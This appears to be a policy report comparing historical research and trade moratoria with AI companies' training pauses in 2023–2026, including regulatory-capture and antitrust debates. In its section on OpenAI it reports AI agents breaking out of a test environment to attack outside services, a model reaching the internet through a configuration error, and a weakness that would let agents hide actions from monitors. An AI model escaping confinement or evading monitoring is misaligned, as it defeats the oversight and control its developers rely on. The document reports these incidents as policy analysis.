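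Nobody inspected laboratories in 1974, yet Berg later recalled that scientists observed the halt everywhere. They had little reason to break it, because the field was small and had no industry yet, most of the delay was over within seven months, and a researcher caught cheating risked losing grants and reputation. A halt called in 1977 might have met much more resistance. Genentech, the first big company in the field, opened in 1976, and in early 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

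Some people distrusted rules that scientists had written for themselves. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for three months, and later extended the halt by another three, while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. This fits Tyler's finding that people care about fair procedure, although one city is weak evidence.

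James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regarded the whole exercise as a mistake because no harm had appeared, though the precautions may have prevented it.

### Two pauses on dangerous virus research

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets through the air. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and the public discussed them.

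The pause lasted a year. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over in countries whose authorities had decided on safety conditions. Scientists elsewhere, and anyone with American funding, were supposed to keep waiting because the US had not finished its rules. A halt can end at different times in different places if nobody thinks a few months' head start will be decisive, but rivals in an AI race would think it will be.

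The researchers continued their pause for ten months past the end date they had set, and nobody is known to have broken it. Italians who had believed the official end date of their lockdown reacted worse to an extension. Perhaps the researchers were more patient because they were extending a promise they had made themselves.

The US government imposed the second pause in October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories. It stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and said the pause would last until a public review produced a new policy. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue. It applied only to federal money, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could carry on. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which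 a committee would weigh the risks and benefits of each proposed experiment, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day.

The government could easily tell when it had met this exit condition, because it only had to adopt a policy, not show that the policy worked. The agency funding the research decided which proposals to send to the committee, and the committee reviewed only three in the first five years. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the policy did not explain when an experiment could be "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous pathogen. Government advisers recommended a wider definition the same year. In May 2025, just before a replacement policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again and write another policy within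 120 days.

The first funding pause therefore ended in an orderly way, and a similar one began seven and a half years later. Parties to an AI halt would also have to choose between an exit condition that is easy to check and one that captures what they care about, because a condition such as "until we have a review system" can be met without making anyone safer.

### The Swiss ban on growing modified crops

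In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters and a majority in every canton approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. The government, parliament and large business associations had opposed it (Marjanović, 2026, *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat*). Parliament then extended the ban to 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025, and has since extended it to the end of 2030, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern*.

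Swiss farmers lose little from the ban. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from modified crops, but that Swiss farmers would gain only modestly from growing them. Many farmers prefer to market their food as free of genetic engineering. Seed companies and plant scientists lose more, though scientists can still run field trials with a permit. The ban is easy to enforce because crops grow in the open and secret sales can't support much of a business.

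Parliament renewed the ban despite the 2012 findings, much as the whaling moratorium continued after scientists had finished the work asked of them. But Swiss voters had never promised to lift the ban once research found no harm. They had set an expiry date, and each time the ban was due to expire, a majority in parliament could choose whether to extend it. The ban's opponents lost those votes, but they could have won them under the same procedure.

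Each renewal also let the Swiss parliament reconsider what the ban should cover. Chandrasekhar and Hunt (2024), in *CRISPR*, describe a possible exception for gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The European Parliament has since backed treating some gene-edited plants like conventional ones, and both sides of the Swiss debate want Switzerland to respond (Schuller, in *Gentech*).

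In February 2026, Swiss opponents of genetic engineering submitted more than 130,000 signatures for a popular vote on stricter permanent rules. Swissinfo's *Anti‑GMO farming campaign gathers 133,000 signatures in Switzerland* reports that they want a risk assessment for every modified organism, labels on products, and controls that continue after the ban expires. The ban's supporters are therefore planning for its end, which they would have had less reason to do if they had expected it to continue automatically.

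This is the best evidence for regular renewal, but it comes from a single country with a parliament accepted as legitimate. The losing side could campaign ahead of the next vote or start its own initiative. Two rival states have no common parliament, so both would have to agree to a renewal.

### When renewal becomes a bargaining chip

When every party has to agree, a temporary moratorium can be renewed for decades, as happened at the WTO. In 1998 its members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and streamed films, while they studied online trade, but the study never produced a permanent rule. They let the moratorium lapse after a failed conference in Seattle in 1999 and restored it two years later. Ambey (2026), in *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*, counts 11 renewals in 27 years.

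The burden fell on governments that might otherwise have taxed digital imports. India, South Africa and Indonesia complained for years about lost revenue. The law firm White & Case cites two estimates in *WTO Extends E-Commerce Tariff Moratorium as Broader Negotiations Continue*. A research paper for the UN's trade body put the potential loss to developing countries at $10 billion in 2017, while a joint study by five international organisations, including the WTO, put the average effect below 0.33% of government revenue. India's interests later changed. Its exports of digitally delivered services reached $328 billion in 2025, and in 2026 it supported an extension to 2030 under certain conditions. The erosion argument omits the possibility that a party's burden can shrink during a long halt.

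Over time, WTO members wrote stricter endings into the e-commerce moratorium. eTrade for all's *WTO e-commerce Moratorium* compares the wording of three renewals. The 2017 renewal simply continued the moratorium until the next conference, while the 2022 renewal included a backstop date after which it would expire unless members extended it. Under the 2024 text, in the WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024), the moratorium "will expire" at the next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. White & Case warned that making expiry the default could make another renewal harder. The US did not join the original 2024 proposal for an extension because it didn't want India and others to use the renewal as a bargaining chip, notably over agriculture.

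Brazil used it that way two years later. Before the March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the US wanted to make the halt permanent, while Brazil proposed extending it to the next conference and creating a committee on digital trade, according to TechCentral's *WTO showdown looms over e-commerce tariff moratorium*. Sources told the news agency AFP that Brazil blocked the final text to protest the lack of progress on agriculture (Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026)). The halt expired on 30 March.

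Accounts differ on who blocked the renewal. In USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the US government says that Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members supported. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) blames Washington for refusing the roughly two-year renewal that Brazil would accept. The US complaint that members would not extend the halt "for longer than two years" partly supports this account. Agriculture and the length of the extension both mattered, according to Business Standard's *India must revisit stance on ecom moratorium at WTO after MC14*. As in Fearon's model, each side held out for its preferred deal even though both said they wanted the halt to continue.

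In May, the US and 18 other members promised one another not to charge such duties for an unspecified period (The Nation Thailand, *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses*). Turkey withdrew its objection to the wider extension, but Brazil did not. A separate agreement on e-commerce has 67 participants, but the proposal to give it WTO recognition is also blocked (Trade β Blog, 2026, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*). In October, the WTO's General Council met for two days and made no decision about the lapsed moratorium (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

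The lapse has done little visible damage. In July, Ambey saw little sign of governments rushing to impose duties. The head of the WTO had predicted this in Yaoundé, saying that such duties take time to set up and that countries hadn't hurried to collect them after the 1999 lapse. Indonesia is better prepared than most to charge them because it already has a customs law for digital goods, with the rates set at zero. After an AI halt lapsed, development could resume faster if developers had their next training runs ready.

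The whaling and e-commerce moratoria failed in opposite ways, since a minority can keep the whaling moratorium in place, whereas a single WTO member could end the e-commerce one. In a two-country AI halt with a renewal date, either government could demand something in return for renewing, as Brazil did. China might want an end to American chip export controls in return for another two years, or the US might want trade concessions. The government more afraid of AI would have less bargaining power, because the other would know how much it wanted the renewal. In the repeated game described earlier, a renewable halt holds if renewal is likely enough, and this kind of bargaining makes renewal less likely.

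### Could a pause last too long instead?

Some critics of an AI pause worry more that it would never end than that it would collapse. In the 2023 debate to which Belrose contributed, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argued that moratoria on technology broadly come in two types. Some are soon lifted, such as those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research. Others become indefinite bans, as he thinks happened with above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and heritable gene editing.

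He put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at 10% to 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions with no predictable end that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, extend a pause meant to be short, or regulate so strictly that building it became impractical. His example of an extended pause is Germany's nuclear moratorium of 2011, which followed the Fukushima accident and was supposed to last three months. It led to a phase-out of nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023.

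Barnett gives several reasons why governments would tend to extend an AI pause:

- Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, since a dangerous one might hide its intentions even under close inspection.
- People might fear the sudden jump in capabilities that built-up computing power would allow once the pause ended.
- Groups with other goals, such as protecting jobs, would have an interest in keeping it.

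In Gan's model, the growing backlog of computing power makes a pause harder to sustain, while Barnett argues that it makes a pause harder to end. Both effects could occur together, with governments growing more afraid each year to restart development and more afraid that a rival already has.

His own account of enforcement implies that a pause could also decay. He thinks that any country that defected could become enormously rich, and that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need something like a global police state. Without a world government, he expects development to continue eventually even if some countries pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose similarly thinks a global pause is unlikely to work and would be harmful if it did. These views are consistent, but they imply that hardening is a danger mainly where enforcement is strong, and decay where it is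 weak.

The halts described so far only partly fit Barnett's two types. Biologists lifted theirs after three years, which is arguably quick. Whaling is a better example of hardening than any he gives, because members of the International Whaling Commission had promised a review by 1990. His nuclear testing example is poor, because the 1958 halt broke down before the 1963 treaty restored part of it. Germany is a weaker example than it looks, because it had already passed a law in 2002 to give up nuclear power and had reversed course only months before Fukushima.

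The Swiss ban fits neither type, because in 21 years Parliament has neither lifted it nor made it permanent. The naval treaty, the soy pact and the e-commerce halt also fit neither type, because each lasted well over a decade and then ended without agreement that it had served its purpose. The soy pact hardened when the traders dropped its renewal dates in 2016, then decayed when they left ten years later.

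Barnett's strongest point is the one about proof, and Asilomar partly answers it. The biologists could not prove recombinant DNA safe either, so they started with the least dangerous experiments and used the results to decide what to allow next. AI developers could similarly raise a limit in small steps. But this method assumes that an early mistake would be small enough to correct, and many supporters of an AI halt doubt that.

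### The cases side by side

The table lists the main halts discussed so far, along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), although it is not a moratorium.

| Halt | Exit terms | Verification | Who bore the cost | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922–36 | Fixed term, then two years' notice | Reports; ships hard to hide | Navies and shipyards; governments saved money | 15 years | Japan gave notice; arms race |
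| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | US: one-year term, then none; USSR: until the West tested | No inspectors; large tests detectable | Weapons laboratories | Under 3 years | USSR resumed; US followed |
| NPT, since 1970 | Decision after 25 years, then no end date | International inspectors | Mostly states without nuclear weapons | 56 years so far | In force; one announced withdrawal |
| Nuclear tests, since the 1990s | No binding terms | Worldwide sensors | Weapons laboratories, lightly | About 30 years so far | Holding among the main powers |
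| Russian missiles, 2019–25 | Until the US deployed similar ones | None agreed | Russia, if it kept its promise | 6 years | Russia ended it |
| Whaling, since 1985/86 | Review by 1990; three-quarters vote to lift | No agreed system | Mainly three whaling countries | About 40 years so far | In force; all three found lawful ways around it |
| Amazon soy, 2006–26 | Short terms; no date after 2016 | Satellites and land register | Landowners who never signed; later the traders | Over 19 years | Traders left |
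| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Vague condition, but a planned meeting | None | A small research field | 7 months for most work | Graded safety rules |
| Bird flu research, 2012–13 | 60 days, then until countries set safety conditions | None | A few dozen researchers | 1 year | Lifted country by country |
| US virus funding, 2014–17 | Until a new policy | Control of grants | About 20 projects | 3 years | Review of each experiment |
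| Swiss modified crops, since 2005 | Terms of three to five years; parliament renews | Permits; visible fields | Seed firms and researchers | 21 years so far | In force to end of 2030 |
| Digital customs duties, 1998–2026 | About two years; renewal by consensus | Duties are public | Governments wanting the revenue | 28 years, with one gap | Lapsed; few signs of new duties |

The halts that lasted or ended in order mostly placed little burden on those who could have broken them. Swiss farmers didn't need modified crops, the main nuclear powers didn't need more tests, and most whaling commission members had no whalers. The biologists gave up more, but only for a short time. A low burden doesn't guarantee success, though. The digital halt lapsed even though it placed little burden on most members.

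The quality of verification doesn't clearly separate the moratoria that ended well from those that ended badly. The soy traders had satellite maps of every field, and the naval powers could see each other's shipyards, but both agreements ended badly. Two of the biology pauses had no inspectors. Good monitoring may matter most when a breach is both tempting and easy to hide, as it would be with AI, and none of these halts combined the two to the same degree.

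Exit terms show no clear pattern either. The Swiss moratorium, which was renewed, and the naval treaty, which collapsed, both had fixed terms, while the test halts of the 1990s have lasted without any agreed terms. New safety rules replaced all three biology halts, but the whaling commission also had a replacement ready and refused to use it. The biologists either ran their halts themselves or depended on a funder whose authority they accepted. None of the orderly endings involved rival states that feared each other.

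Even a clearer pattern would be weak evidence of cause. Suppose that six of the twelve cases had good exit terms, and that four of those six turned out well, compared with two of the other six. If exit terms had no effect and six of the twelve cases turned out well anyway, a gap at least that large in favour of good exit terms would occur by chance 28% of the time. That probability would fall to 4% if the split were five against one.

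These calculations also assume that the cases are a random sample, but people remember and study the famous ones. A six-month pause that a few laboratories kept and then forgot is unlikely to have been studied. Exit terms were not random either, because parties that trust each other and expect to agree find it easier to write a clear ending. Their halts would probably go better even without one. Short halts in small research fields also differ from treaties between great powers in so many ways that no one can tell which difference mattered.

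Even the outcomes depend on who is judging and when. People who wanted the whaling moratorium to survive count it as a success, while those who had expected it to end count it as a failure. If the table had been drawn up in December 2025, it would have listed both the soy pact and the digital halt among the survivors.

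## Company slowdowns since 2023 and the charge that a halt freezes rivals

None of the halts compared so far concerned AI. The closest evidence comes from AI companies, which have made several promises since 2023 to stop if their systems became too dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training for days or weeks, and each decided for itself when to resume.

### A letter nobody followed and a pledge nobody policed

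In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, who launched a rival AI company that July. The signatories wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and covered every key developer, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. No major developer stopped, and no government imposed a pause. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5.

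In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. To him, studying the models of 2023 to learn how to control later ones was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. His argument resembles Bostrom's case for pausing late and is reasonable, but it also suits his company, which was still catching up in 2023 and is now among the leaders.

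In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The companies set their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had crossed them. They had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in the assessment. Four more companies signed later. In 2025 the evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies of this kind.

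Anthropic had already made a similar promise in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards in place. It also promised to define the ASL-4 safety level before releasing a model at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 at the lower level without publishing everything it had promised about ASL-4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old wording, and that its policy did state which abilities would put a model at ASL-4.

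In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped the promise to pause, which had lasted less than two and a half years. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is the clearest case in AI of restraint giving way to competition, the fourth step of the erosion argument. Anthropic's problem was that the promise bound Anthropic and not its rivals, rather than the lack of an exit condition. The old policy already implied one, since development could resume once the safeguards had caught up.

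### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services not named in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped using its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. In early August, it found signs that Astra, its next model, might be able to break into well-protected systems without human guidance.

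On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, for the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company gathered "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but smaller runs continued. The company's newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, added that the pause did not cover all research, training or products.

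The large run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety and security requirements were in place by then, although some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The company also published a test that gave models a very hard task and tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

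OpenAI had not said in advance how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not check whether it had met its condition. The tests also covered Astra, while the restarted run was meant to produce later versions of it. Two rival states could have disputed whether the test results applied to those later versions, but OpenAI alone judged whether it had met the condition it set for itself.

About three weeks after the restart, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source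 software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and concluded that agents no longer had an easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The outside review was useful, but the restart didn't depend on it, and training had already been running again for three weeks when the findings were reported.

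OpenAI adopted an internal rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If staff receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. No accident prompted the delay. He said the company wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Smaller research projects continue. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100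 others. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on its successors.

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over a Chinese one.

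A six-week delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's pace of progress. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it would have at the old speed.

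Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that nobody will see the day training begins. But the blogger believes some delay took place, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk provides weak outside verification, and a secret government programme would not face it.

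The table compares the promises and pauses.

| Promise or pause | Trigger | Exit condition | Judge | Outside verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | GPT-4 | At least six months | None named | Wanted, with no method | No major developer stopped |
| Seoul pledges, 2024 | Risk above a company's own threshold | Risk back below it | Each company | Optional | Twelve published policies by 2025 |
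| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023–26 | Models outgrow safeguards | Safeguards catch up | Anthropic | Not required | Dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Hugging Face attack; Astra's abilities | New requirements and evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Not required for restart | Large run resumed on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Model reached the internet | Flaws found and repaired | OpenAI | Earlier review; fixes not verified | Resumed after 11 days |
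| Anthropic, from November 2026 | None; a precaution | Satisfactory security and alignment | Anthropic | Evaluators inside, with no say over the date | Training due in January, unless extended |

### Who gains when everyone slows down

A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. If all the companies slow down together, each keeps its place in the market, earns money for longer from the models it has already built, and can put off paying for the next one. A leading company that cared only about profit would therefore avoid slowing down alone and campaign for a collective slowdown.

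David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made this accusation in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its biggest firms, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of the same thing in 2023. Meta was releasing open models at the time, so it had a commercial interest in the argument too.

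Both proposals of 30 November gave critics new grounds for objection. Amodei wants Congress to make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor, and to let an agency extend the wait. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that regulation would let laboratories with "armies of lawyers" write the rules and shut others out. He also asks who would restrain the officials in charge of the off switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

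A start-up like his would probably be exempt, because Amodei's principles apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier. The rules would begin to apply to a new company just as it became a serious rival, and it would then have to build the monitoring, testing and legal departments that its older competitors already had.

OpenAI's plan raises a different worry about who writes the rules. Under the plan, developers would agree on successive capability limits, measured mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to guessing among ten equally likely next words, so lower scores are better. OpenAI has promised to publish its own scores. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes the scores are hard to compare between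 companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores because they come from OpenAI's internal code. A company whose progress came mainly from better reasoning could also stay within such a limit for longer than one that relied on larger training runs.

Amodei's last principle would be hardest on open models. It would let authorities block a model that passes a given level of ability without security to match. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights can do neither, so it might be unable to comply however much it spent. Supporters of the rule would answer that this is why a highly capable open model is more dangerous. They could be right, and the rule would still remove a source of low-priced competition for the companies that proposed it.

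The timing also bears on the charge. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, in the largest public offering on record, and Amodei published his essay eleven days later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his first essay, and updates to its top models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. OpenAI explained the August pause in the same newsletter issue in which it celebrated its revenue and the arrival of advertising in 31 more European markets.

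These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Most proposals for an AI halt, including that of Scher and colleagues, would leave existing models on sale, so a company that stops training loses money later, when it would have released its next model. The listing also creates pressure in both directions, because new shareholders want growth. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for listings, yet they took opposite positions within days of each other. OpenAI paused some training, while Anthropic said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

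Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but the rise doesn't show whether investors expected the delay to be costly. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches notes. The essay also described how Anthropic was replacing other companies' software with its own, and the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on that news.

### What the companies gave up

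Companies have sometimes slowed down alone, when it could only hurt them, and this is the best answer to the charge. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, because Amodei hoped to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Holding the model back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

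Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, which Amodei says used up much of a lead of several months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays" since then. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Neither company has published a figure, and both have reasons to exaggerate. Still, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so such delays do give rivals an opening.

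Parts of Amodei's legislative plan are also hard to explain as regulatory capture. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could mostly exceed, and he would keep developers liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed every rule. A company that wanted rules to protect it would instead ask for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded anyone who complied from lawsuits.

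He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI promised to match this. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company provides the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Thezvi also supports independently audited risk reports, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game.

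Some of the pressure to slow down came from employees. In July, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere joined one of the earlier calls that Constantin thinks influenced OpenAI's plan. Amodei took the name for his goal from an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees who own shares would gain from a cartel, but that is a roundabout way to explain why more than a thousand people asked their own employers for restraint.

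Albergotti, a technology journalist, thinks Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also cites Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but calls the company hypocritical because building AI while warning about it makes building AI look acceptable. The companies' behaviour fits a mixture of sincerity and self-interest.

Rivals and voters can see that Amodei's company is near the front and judges its own progress, but they can't see his motives. A company shows good faith more convincingly by slowing down alone than by asking for a rule that binds everyone, but slowing down alone also puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

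### When rivals agree to slow down

OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The obvious remedy, a meeting where the companies agree on a pace, could be illegal. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

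American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed to postpone their next models, customers would wait longer for better products and have fewer reasons to switch, much as if the companies had agreed to limit output. Good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under that ruling, rivals can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unsafe, as many supporters of an AI slowdown do.

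Authorities have also acted against agreements to slow technology down. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. In both cases the delay harmed the public, whereas an AI pause is supposed to protect it. A court might accept that distinction, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to let their client be the test case. Brazilian investigators treated even the soy pact as a possible cartel, although it protected forests.

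Public offers to slow down also carry some antitrust risk. In June, Anthropic promised to slow down only if every rival did the same. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, of using a conference call with investors to invite its main competitor to collude on prices. The two cases are similar in form because each company said publicly what it would do if others followed, though Anthropic's offer was to reduce danger, not to raise prices.

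*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four ways developers could stop when tests reveal dangerous abilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, all hire the same auditor and stop if any model failed, or follow a legal requirement. The agreement and the shared auditor carry the greatest antitrust risk. A voluntary pause, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic have done, is lawful as long as each company decides alone. A legally required pause is lawful because a government imposes it, and the companies may lobby for it together.

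Antitrust law therefore pushes companies towards either the weakest form of restraint or the one that needs a government. The US Defense Production Act offers an option in between. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, under official supervision, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. No one has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI research, and President Trump's opposition to slowing down makes an early test unlikely.

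A treaty would largely remove this obstacle, since companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with their competitors. So companies' failure to coordinate is poor evidence that governments could not make them slow down.

### American fears and Chinese suspicions

Governments make the same accusation against each other. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he didn't know whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said China might not pause, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Amodei also rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

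Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that talk of a US-China race to superintelligence goes well beyond the evidence about what China's leaders are trying to do. If he is right, American fears of a rival may help to create one. thezvi thinks the US lead is large enough that competition with China is not a strong objection to slowing down. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. Amodei's answer would help to distinguish a fear of losing the race from a belief that it should continue.

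Americans' public statements give China grounds for suspicion. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the US must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, the US restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused the US of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony".

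Amodei's plan combines both policies. He wants the US to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and thezvi lists three bills on chips and related exports among Amodei's requests. In his first essay, Amodei promises that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He wrote this to reassure American readers, but a Chinese official could read it as an admission that pacing is meant to keep the US ahead.

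Chinese statements rarely address a pause directly. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct others and barriers built on technological monopolies. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, responded to the 2023 pause letter by saying that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity.

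But some leading Chinese scientists support limits on AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, several of them, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That rule has a similar purpose to Amodei's waiting period, so a limit on self-improving AI might be easier to present in China as a shared safety rule than a cap on computing power would be, since a cap would look like an extension of chip controls.

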